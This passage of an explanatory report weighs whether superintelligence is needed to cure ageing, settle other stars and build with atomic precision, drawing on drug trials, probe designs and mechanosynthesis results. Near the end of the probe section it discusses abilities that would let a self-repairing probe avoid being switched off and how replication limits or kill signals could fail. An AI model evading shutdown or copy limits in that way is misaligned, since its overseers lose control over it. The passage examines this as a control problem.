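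Senolytic drugs instead kill senescent cells, which no longer function normally but stay in the body and release inflammatory signals that affect the cells around them. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists clearing senescent cells among the methods that have lengthened animals' lives. It also lists silencing a single gene, which nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. But worms are far simpler than people, and no rapamycin result in the mouse programme comes close to doubling lifespan.

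### Making old cells young again

To live for centuries, people who are already old would need doctors to undo much of the damage in their bodies. If an 80-year-old man's risk of death just stopped rising today, it would stay at about 5 per cent a year, and he would live only another 19 years on average. Some people hope that molecular machines will one day repair cells directly, but researchers are already testing a biological method.

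Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryonic-like state. A nerve or liver cell that went all the way back would no longer work as one. Partial reprogramming therefore uses some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope of making a cell younger without changing its type.

Life Biosciences, a biotechnology company, is running the first trial of this method in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a modified virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into damaged cells in the eye. Patients then take the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to switch the genes on. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, an ophthalmologist in California injected ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

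The company reported on its first three patients in October. According to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026), the treatment appeared safe and two of the patients showed early signs of better vision. According to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*, none of the three had had a serious adverse event eight weeks after the injection. Two had improved on a test of how well they could detect light across their field of vision, gaining more than 4 decibels at 28 per cent or more of the points tested.

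These gains are weak evidence that the treatment works, because the trial has no placebo group and people can improve on such tests through practice alone. The safety result matters more for now, because it has allowed the company to triple the dose. The trial is due to enrol 18 people and finish in March 2032, according to the registry entry in Tundra Space's *A Phase 1 Single Dose Study to Evaluate the Safety and Tolerability*. Doctors will follow the participants for up to five years.

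The eye is a convenient place to start because it is small and fairly separate from the rest of the body, but a treatment for ageing would have to work in nearly every organ. Life Biosciences has had promising results in mice with a liver disease, which is encouraging because liver cells divide quickly and interact a lot with other organs. But *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, argues that the parts of the body depend on one another so closely that inhibiting ageing without serious side effects would be extremely complex. If that is right, defeating ageing will probably take many more rounds of trials, even if ER-100 succeeds.

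### What AI speeds up

Researchers developed rapamycin and reprogramming largely without AI. The clearest example of what AI can add is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This progressive scarring of the lungs mostly affects older people, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine developed the drug using two narrow AI programs. One searched biological data and identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and the other designed a molecule to block it.

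Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. In a mid-stage trial of one of its drugs, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

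In July 2026 Insilico announced the start of its final-stage (Phase 3) trial, and it expects the first results by December 2029. Once a drug candidate exists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic," the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

The company identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, so the process would take nearly eleven years. Even if a superintelligence had done the first 18 months of work instantly, the process would take more than nine years.

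The time a drug needs to act in the body explains only part of the delay. Each patient in the Phase 3 trial takes the drug for a year, but Insilico's schedule allows more than two years to recruit 320 patients at about 50 sites, and another ten months after the last patient finishes for analysis, the application and official review. More hospitals, more money and quicker regulators could shorten these steps without superintelligence. Better thinking could also help by identifying the patients most likely to benefit or designing a trial that needs fewer of them. But measuring what a drug does over a year still takes a year, unless some early sign reliably predicts the later result.

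This problem is extreme for drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades. Even in mice, the programme's first rapamycin study began in 2006 and reported in 2009. The length of a human trial would depend on how well the drug works. If 5,000 men aged 70 took a drug that completely stopped their death rate from rising, and another 5,000 took a placebo, then by the Gompertz formula about 530 of the treated men and 650 of the placebo group would die within five years. That gap is too large to be luck. A drug that cut death rates by only 5 per cent would prevent about 30 deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce.

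Ageing clocks, which use proteins or chemical marks on DNA to estimate how far a person's body has aged, might make trials much shorter. But a drug could improve the reading without lengthening life, so researchers would first have to check the clock against what happens to people over many years. Insilico uses such clocks to choose drug targets, and Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib will eventually treat ageing itself. The company accepts that its laboratory results don't yet establish that the drug can do this.

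### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI because he runs Anthropic, but he has also worked as a biologist. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A single copy might fall just short of superintelligence, but millions working together would almost certainly be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

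He estimates that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new ways of measuring living things or intervening in them, such as gene editing with CRISPR. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

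Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some problems, constraints from laws and human behaviour, and the laws of physics. He thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important once clinical trials begin. These limits make him doubt that AI could make a century of progress in one year, since some experiments have to follow others, and cells and animals take time to respond.

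Amodei is more optimistic about clinical trials than Zhavoronkov's experience suggests. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well and were approved in nine months. The imaginary trial of 70-year-olds supports his point about study size, since a drug that stopped ageing could be tested on far fewer people than a weak one. But vaccine trials can be quick because people might catch the infection within weeks. Even a perfect treatment for ageing would take years to test if researchers counted only deaths, and Amodei agrees that faster progress may depend on reliable measures of ageing.

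His evidence that cleverness is the main bottleneck is also selective. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity in hindsight, but his list leaves out the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. Epoch's tests suggest that the leading models of late 2026 are still bad at choosing among such ideas.

The boldest part of the forecast is that human lifespan could double to about 150 years. Amodei calls this "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, as he acknowledges, and Olshansky's data show that the trend has since slowed. By the Gompertz formula, an average life of 150 years would require cutting death rates at every age by about 99.8 per cent, unless the rates rose more slowly with age. The past trend therefore helps little in predicting when treatments for ageing will arrive. Amodei also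 cites drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 per cent, but the same gains in people would still leave most of them well short of 150.

His forecast is about how quickly treatments will arrive, whether or not his dates are right. He thinks human biologists would make the same progress by themselves in 50 to 100 years, and he expects most cancer to disappear this century at the current pace of human science. If he is right about the treatments but wrong about AI, people will still get them, but decades later.

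### Required, or only faster?

Superintelligence doesn't seem to be physically necessary for defeating ageing. A better argument for needing it is that the work would be too long and complicated for people to finish alone. Ageing may have many causes, and some may become apparent only when people live much longer than anyone has. The longest verified life lasted 122 years, so nobody knows which diseases would kill a person of 200. Medical research has also become less productive by some measures, as Bloom and colleagues found with cancer trials.

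But people would have a lot of time and strong reasons to continue. If each round of research took as long as rentosertib's, 27 successive rounds would fit into 300 years, with thousands of projects in each. Funding would probably last too. Bostrom cites the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who pointed out that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to people while extra years of life remain valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. And if new causes of death appear only at 200, a superintelligence might also have to wait for some people to reach that age.

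AI below superintelligence would make success even more likely. Narrow AI programs already help researchers choose drug targets and design molecules, and general models could take over more of the planning and analysis. Trials would still take time, so superintelligence would add little unless it could learn much more from each one, such as by simulating the body accurately enough to replace many experiments. That would be a large advantage, but only in speed, so superintelligence is probably not needed to defeat ageing, either in principle or in practice, as long as civilisation survives and keeps supporting the research.

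Speed matters far more to people who are already alive. They don't need a complete cure at once, because a treatment that gave them 20 more years might keep them alive until a better one arrived. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) begins its argument for taking this possibility seriously with a radio debate. The biologist David Sinclair, who later helped invent ER-100, suggested that medicine could lengthen human life only modestly, by perhaps 30 per cent. His opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey thought Kass was right.

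To save someone from ageing, new treatments would have to add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries is now rising by less than four months a year. By the Gompertz formula, a 60-year-old man has about 23 years left, enough for only two rounds of research as long as rentosertib's. He may well need something like Amodei's compressed century, unless one of the current approaches works much better than anyone has yet shown or brain preservation lets him wait.

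## Can people settle other stars without superintelligence?

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use is outside the solar system, so settling other stars matters to anyone who measures humanity's potential by the number of good lives it could contain. But the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.4 light years away, so settlers or machines there would wait nearly nine years for an answer from Earth. This delay is the main reason to think that settlement might require superintelligence. Nobody can foresee every problem that will come up around another star, and people on Earth will be too far away to help with the unexpected ones. How serious the delay is depends on how much thinking each part of the job takes, from the flight to mining, manufacturing and starting a society.

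### Getting there and stopping

Five spacecraft have left the solar system or are leaving it, according to the astronomer Phil Plait in *NASA has launched five interstellar missions* (2026). The nonprofit Fermi Explorer wants to send the first spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, launching before the end of 2029 for less than $15 million. General AI models, including Claude and GPT, helped plan the route, according to the Chinese news report *小型探测器拟2029年底前飞往半人马座α星* (张, 2026). Plait thinks the mission is feasible, but the flight would take just under 80,000 years.

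Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, aimed to make the trip in about 20 years. Lasers on the ground would shine 100 gigawatts of light on a sail four metres wide and weighing about a gram, pushing it and a tiny probe to 20 per cent of the speed of light in ten minutes. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that researchers combined tens of lasers in the laboratory. But correcting the beam for air turbulence would take millions of adjustments a second, and the cost of laser power would have to fall from $100 a watt to between 1 and 5 cents.

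Starshot has been on hold since 2024. In *Starshot is a success part I* (2026), the physicist James Benford argues that it hasn't failed, because its first phase found credible solutions to the main problems, though he accepts that these are only concepts that still need experiments. He led the project's sail team for several years, so he is not a neutral judge. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, describes a reflective sheet 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square, but a full sail would have several thousand times the area. NASA still funds research on sending a swarm of tiny probes to Proxima Centauri, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (2026).

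Milner promised $100 million, and Benford estimates that the first phase cost about $25 million. That is very little for a project of this size, so the slow progress is weak evidence about what human engineers could do in a century of well-funded work.

A Starshot probe would fly straight past its target, whereas settlers have to stop. With no laser waiting at the other end, they would probably have to brake with a rocket and carry the fuel. The mass they need at the start of braking, as a multiple of the mass they want to land, is:

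mass ratio = e^(artanh(*v*)/*u*)

Here *v* is the ship's speed and *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put *u* at about 0.04 for a very efficient fission rocket. A ship travelling at half the speed of light would then need about a million tonnes for every tonne it landed, compared with 3.5 tonnes at 5 per cent of the speed of light.

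Slower ships are also safer, because a grain of dust would hit a ship at 99 per cent of light speed with nearly 5,000 times as much energy as at 5 per cent. At the lower speed, the trip to Alpha Centauri would take 88 years, so the ship would need robots or a crew to replace worn parts. But engineers could plan the route and braking before launch, and an ordinary computer could carry out the plan, so the trip would require reliability much more than intelligence.

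### Machines that build machines

After stopping, the ship would have to build an industry out of rock and ice. No ship could carry a whole industrial economy, so most designs call for a small factory that builds a larger one, which then builds more ships. A spacecraft that copies itself this way is called a self-replicating probe. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) credits Michael Arbib with first proposing such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974.

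The theory is older, and comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. His self-copying machine uses its instructions twice. It first follows them to build a new machine that has no instructions, and then copies the instructions into the new machine without interpreting them. This avoids a problem that made some people think self-copying was impossible, which was that a machine's complete description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

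*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two versions of von Neumann's idea of a machine that copies itself. In the first, a machine in a "sea" of spare parts picks them up one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together, with no understanding of what it is making. The second is a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states, which von Neumann used to prove mathematically that a pattern can build a copy of itself.

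Self-copying therefore doesn't require great intelligence, as bacteria also show. But von Neumann supplied his machine with finished parts, and a probe would have to make its own. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, notes that building self-copying machines has turned out to be harder than proving they can exist. Useful ones would need a lot of computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing.

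In a 1980 NASA summer study, a team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath). The factory would use local materials and established industrial processes to expand and eventually copy itself. People on Earth could reprogram it remotely, so it would need much less independence than a factory at another star.

The same year, the engineer Robert Freitas worked out an interstellar version in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). His fusion-powered ship has a mass of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and travels at 12 per cent of the speed of light. It brakes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne seed. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and over the next 500 the factory builds one new ship. The seed grows by only about 1.3 per cent a year, but without that growth it would take 390,000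 years to build the ship.

Freitas divides the work among 13 kinds of robot. For example, miners dig up ore, chemists refine it, and verifiers check what the other robots produce. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) also treats a probe as a group of different machines that can only replicate together, rather than as a single machine that copies itself like a bacterium. Dividing the work makes the job easier for AI, because most of the robots only need to handle a narrow task, and only the computers that coordinate them need to understand the whole operation.

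### Closure and the problem of chips

The "closure" of a self-copying system is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) says that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, mainly because making computer chips takes heavy, high-tech equipment. Designs for use near Earth can avoid the problem by importing the parts that are hardest to make, called "vitamins". In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), vitamins make up 1 to 5 per cent of the replicated machines, and one spacecraft brings enough for 3,000 robots. The robots make the rest from the asteroid, including simple tools with gears, springs and cams.

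Importing parts from Earth works much less well at another star. Freitas's seed grows about 780-fold, so if just 1 per cent of the finished factory had to come from Earth, the ship would have to bring about 3,500 tonnes of parts, nearly eight times the mass of the seed. It would also have to carry parts for every later ship. A probe whose descendants are to spread across the galaxy therefore needs practically full closure.

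Freitas assumed that his probe would make its own chips, which nearly made the design unworkable. Using figures from 1970s factories, he estimated that a kilogram of machinery produces electronics about 1,600 times more slowly than it produces ordinary parts. Making the electronics therefore seemed to require 709 tonnes of machines, far more than the whole seed. He solved this by having half the machines spend their first 267 years making more of themselves before switching to electronics. That reduced the initial mass to about 82 tonnes, but it requires general-purpose robots to rebuild themselves into a chip factory, which is one of the most optimistic assumptions in the design.

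Later designs try to make the problem smaller. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping* proposes starting with simple machines on the Moon, with each generation building more advanced ones until the industry can make everything it needs. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), by Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein, proposes small spacecraft that copy only part of themselves. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Alex Ellery describes a lunar industry that recycles its chemicals and reaches full closure with some material from asteroids. He concludes that closure favours simple over sophisticated technology. He has also worked on 3D-printing neural-network circuits from local materials.

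A probe that needs more computing power has to make more advanced chips, which makes it harder for the probe to produce all of its own parts. Putting a superintelligence on board would therefore make the probe harder to copy, unless the superintelligence could run on simple hardware. A superintelligence might still help by designing a better chip factory, but it could do that before launch, and human engineers could do the same with enough time.

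### From one star to billions

After 37 doublings, one probe would become 137 billion, more than the 100 billion stars in a common estimate for the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg use an estimate of 250 billion, which would take one more doubling. At 1,000 years per doubling, as in Freitas's design, 37 doublings would take 37,000 years.

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 5 per cent of the speed of light would take two million years to cross it. Probes that moved at that speed in hops of 10 light years, and spent 1,000 years copying themselves at each stop, would take 12 million years. Freitas estimated that exploring the whole galaxy would take about ten million years. These periods are short compared with the lifetimes of most stars, so people wouldn't need superintelligence to make the ships faster unless they had a reason to hurry.

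Armstrong and Sandberg consider a much more ambitious project: sending probes directly to every galaxy still reachable as the universe expands. Mercury would first be taken apart and turned into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each collector would help power the next round of mining, so the work would speed up and take about 31 years in total. The swarm would power a launcher, so the probes would carry fuel only for braking.

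| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe at launch | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures assume two probes are sent to each galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, because dust would destroy some of them. They also assume that the part of each probe that lands and copies itself weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by comparing it to an acorn, which weighs one gram and can build an oak tree. But an acorn grows in soil and air that already suit it, and it doesn't have to build a rocket. A 30-gram factory might also need something like atomically precise manufacturing. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator instead, collecting the energy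 for the fusion probes would take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the plan. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, the mass needed to stop a 30-gram replicator would rise from about 31 tonnes to roughly 9,500 tonnes. Lower efficiency would be a serious problem for reaching other galaxies at half the speed of light, but it would matter much less for settling the Milky Way slowly.

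"Eternity in Six Hours" doesn't specify how intelligent the AI has to be. It assumes that humans can eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task that can be performed, and it treats self-replicators and AI as plausible within the next few millennia. The AI could even consist of programmed living cells or modified animal brains. So the paper's calculation depends on extremely broad and reliable automation, but doesn't seem to require AI that thinks far beyond the human level.

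### Errors, breakdowns and cost

Some researchers claim that self-replicating probes will necessarily fail after a certain number of generations, a claim Ashworth (2022) examines in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*. Probes that failed this way would explore only a small part of the galaxy. Crossing it in hops of 10 light years would take about 10,000 generations, so even a low rate of uncorrected errors could be fatal.

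Errors in the instructions are probably the easier kind to prevent. Freitas gives each seed six memory stores, each with a full description of the ship and factory. Computers compare several stores before copying them, so a mistake in just one isn't passed on. A store holds about nine trillion bits. Suppose one bit in a billion goes wrong in each store, independently of the other stores. Each store would then contain about 9,000 errors, but the chance that the same bit was wrong in two out of three stores would be only about 3 in 100,000 per generation. Even over 10,000 generations, there would be about a three-in-four chance that no error was passed on.

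Comparing the stores doesn't help if the original design has a flaw, because every store will contain it. It also doesn't stop machines from wearing out. Freitas estimates that the factory would need 7,700 maintenance robots, plus 154,000 tonnes of repair shops and spares over 500 years, which is nearly half the factory's own mass. He based this on the Daedalus starship, which, like the factory, exists only as a design. Nobody has run an automated factory for even a small part of 500 years.

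The best response is to test the whole process in the solar system first, as Freitas suggests. A signal from Jupiter reaches Earth in less than an hour, so people could correct the design when something fails. Starting there would also reduce the cost. Freitas estimates that a complete ship would cost about $100 trillion, but a seed landed on one of Jupiter's moons could build the factory and then the first ship, so people would have to pay only for the seed. They would, however, have to wait about 1,000 years. A society without superintelligence would mainly need the patience to continue the project for that long, which may be harder to find than the technical ability.

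### Starting a society

Most people would see little value in a galaxy full of factories if nobody lived there. The most obvious solution is to send a crew. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would already be a self-replicating probe, and they estimate it would weigh thousands of tons. The crew could deal with unexpected problems themselves, so the ship might need no AI beyond ordinary tools.

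Keeping a crew alive would be difficult, because the ship would have to recycle its air, water and food for decades or centuries. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona. Oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump in more, which nobody could do for a ship between stars. But this was one early attempt, and people could spend centuries improving such systems in orbit around the Sun before anyone's life depended on them.

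Machines could also travel ahead of the settlers and build them somewhere to live, such as a rotating station made from an asteroid. Another possibility is to send frozen embryos and have machines raise the first generation. Ordinary parents raise children without superhuman intelligence, but no machine has done it, and experimenting on children would raise ethical objections.

Whole brain emulation would make the trip much easier if it worked. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of one brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, so a gram of the densest memory they consider could hold the records for everyone in Britain. Emulated people could also run the factory. They wouldn't be superintelligent if they thought at normal speed, but running them much faster could produce what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence.

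### How much intelligence does a probe need?

Without people or emulations on board, the AI would have to be much more capable. Freitas and Gilbreath accept that designers can't foresee everything that might go wrong, so the machines would need goals and some ability to solve problems by themselves. Freitas bases his computers on the Daedalus design, which required "lateral thinking and intuition", and says his would have to be at least ten times more complex. These computers would choose a suitable moon, find ore, schedule production and respond to emergencies for a thousand years.

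Settling another star by probe sounds more like the work of a large, competent engineering organisation than of a superintelligence. The designers could do most of the inventing before launch and store their instructions on the probe. The probe would also have plenty of time. A nine-year wait for advice would be too long during a fire, but would hardly matter for improving a refinery over the next 500 years. Probes farther away could get advice from their neighbours, which might be only 10 light years away.

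The general models of late 2026 have some of the necessary abilities, but they are not yet reliable enough. In Epoch's tests they often stopped at their first attempt, which would be dangerous in a system that had to run for centuries without supervision. The tests also measured only work done on a computer, whereas a probe would have to dig, refine materials and make repairs in places nobody had visited. Better robots and long trials on the Moon and asteroids could provide much of what is missing. These designs don't seem to require an AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

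Controlling the probe may be harder than making it intelligent enough. It would combine autonomy, generality and expert ability, so it would not be Tool AI by Aguirre's definition. The NASA team listed four abilities that would let a machine avoid being switched off: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. A probe that repairs itself for centuries would probably need most of them.

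Freitas and Gilbreath suggest writing a limit on the number of copies into the machines' instructions and letting a signal from Earth cut their power. But the signal would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and a fault could disable the limit. They also warn that if one machine began copying itself at the expense of its other work, its descendants could eventually outnumber the rest.

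A society that gave up superintelligence because it couldn't guarantee control might therefore refuse to launch these probes too. It could still send slow ships with crews who supervised narrower machines, if it learned to keep a closed ecosystem working. So superintelligence is probably not necessary for settling the galaxy, even in practice, if civilisation lasts long enough to do the engineering and someone is willing to pay for ships that won't arrive in their lifetime.

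## Does building with atomic precision take superhuman design?

The 30-gram factories in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would probably depend on atomically precise manufacturing, making large products by placing atoms or molecules in exact positions. Eric Drexler has argued since 1981 that this is possible, but nobody has come close to doing it. A superintelligence might quickly supply a good design if that is the main thing missing, but it would still have to wait for results if the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

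### Between the chip factory and the cell

Chip factories make parts only nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, but they handle atoms in bulk, so no two transistors match atom for atom. Cells are more precise. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids one by one in the order a gene specifies, so nearly every copy of a protein has the same atoms in the same places. But cells work in water and can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other modern industrial materials. Drexler wants to combine the cell's precision with a much wider range of materials.

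Most of today's nanotechnology is less ambitious than building with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that reviewed the subject around 2015, points out that carbon nanotubes count as nanotechnology but don't let anyone manufacture large objects to a design.

Drexler's most detailed plans are in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory he proposed would take in a solution of small organic molecules, sort them, bond them into tiny parts and join those into larger and larger ones. It would need roughly an hour to make a one-kilogram object measuring about 20 centimetres. The object could be another factory, and Drexler calculated that such systems could double an economy's stock of equipment in less than three hours.

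The computers Drexler proposed would carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt. His materials would be more than ten times as strong as ordinary steel wire, so spacecraft could be much lighter. In medicine, molecular machines could work directly on the parts of a cell. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) also suggested taking frozen tissue apart layer by layer to work out the structure it had before freezing, which would interest anyone who hopes medicine will one day revive preserved brains.

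### Drexler's argument

The 1981 paper starts from the fact that cells already contain molecular motors, bearings and pumps. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins and build machines from them. These machines would then build a second generation from stiffer materials, by holding reacting molecules in exactly the right positions. The second generation could work without water, in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures.

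Chemists in 1981 couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler answered that an engineer doesn't have to understand every protein. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be 10^600 to choose from. He was right that people could learn to design proteins, and AI models now do it routinely. Cells show that proteins can form complex machines. The serious doubt is whether protein machines could build successors so different from themselves.

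Drexler also argued that mistakes don't have to ruin the products. Some cells copy DNA with about one error per 100 billion letters, because they check the copies for errors. If a machine misplaces one molecule in 1,000 and its inspection misses one mistake in 1,000, about one placement in a million will stay wrong.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these ideas was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he imagined a machine that used tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

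*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the two men's letters. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, by positioning whole molecules whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that a machine that worked like a ribosome would need water, so it couldn't make anything unstable in water. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. They would use conveyors and mechanical arms to keep reactive molecules apart until they met in the right place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

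In his final letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also weak. Drexler wrote in a 2004 letter, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse it. Researchers have since carried out precisely positioned reactions in a vacuum, but nobody has yet shown that there are enough reliable reactions to build a factory.

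The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) is more cautious than either man. Its committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But a practical factory would need very few mistakes, very high speed and almost no wasted energy, and the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how far real machines would meet these requirements. It noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

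The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite came 54 years later. The committee recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

### Building with a microscope

Researchers have followed two routes. One uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose very sharp tip moves just above a surface and can push or lift single atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler's team at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms (Rintamaki, 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*). Those atoms only rested on the surface, but a machine part needs strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used a related microscope to remove and replace single silicon atoms, which do form such bonds.

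The most advanced work now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Researchers using an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope rarely know how the atoms at the end of its tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company reversed this setup. Tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface and act as the tips, while the moving probe ends in a flat silicon face, on which the researchers build. After using one molecule, they move the probe to a fresh one.

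In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that each carried a pair of carbon atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive site, brought the site into contact with a molecule, and pulled away, leaving the carbon pair on the silicon. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added carbon pairs to ones already in place, making chains of four atoms.

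In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried placing carbon on silicon without preparing a site first, and had much less success. They then redesigned the molecule so that it removed silicon atoms instead, and used it to carve patterns of about ten atoms. The table combines the results of all three studies.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
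| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on unprepared silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove one silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These rates are impressive for single reactions, but errors add up quickly. Placing two carbon pairs side by side and extending both would work about 70 per cent of the time. Even at the best rate for placing carbon, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is about one in a trillion.

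The smallest self-copying machine in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms and tolerates one error in 100 million operations, according to Freitas and Merkle. CBN's best failure rate in placing carbon is nearly three million times higher. All 163 attempts to remove silicon succeeded, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Builders can tolerate more errors if they can see and undo them, as Blue and colleagues did once by removing a stray silicon atom.

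Speed is an even bigger problem. CBN's procedure is slow because the microscope has to take a new image after each small step towards the surface. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a different system, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in which an AI arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface. This took about 900 moves of roughly a minute each, spread over 25 hours, and people still had to repair the tip occasionally.

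At one atom a minute, a machine with 20 million atoms would take 38 years to build. Drexler expects a molecular arm to perform more than a million operations per second, because an arm a million times shorter can move back and forth about a million times as often. The slowness of today's microscopes is therefore weak evidence against his estimate, but nobody has built an arm that could test it.

### Building with DNA and proteins

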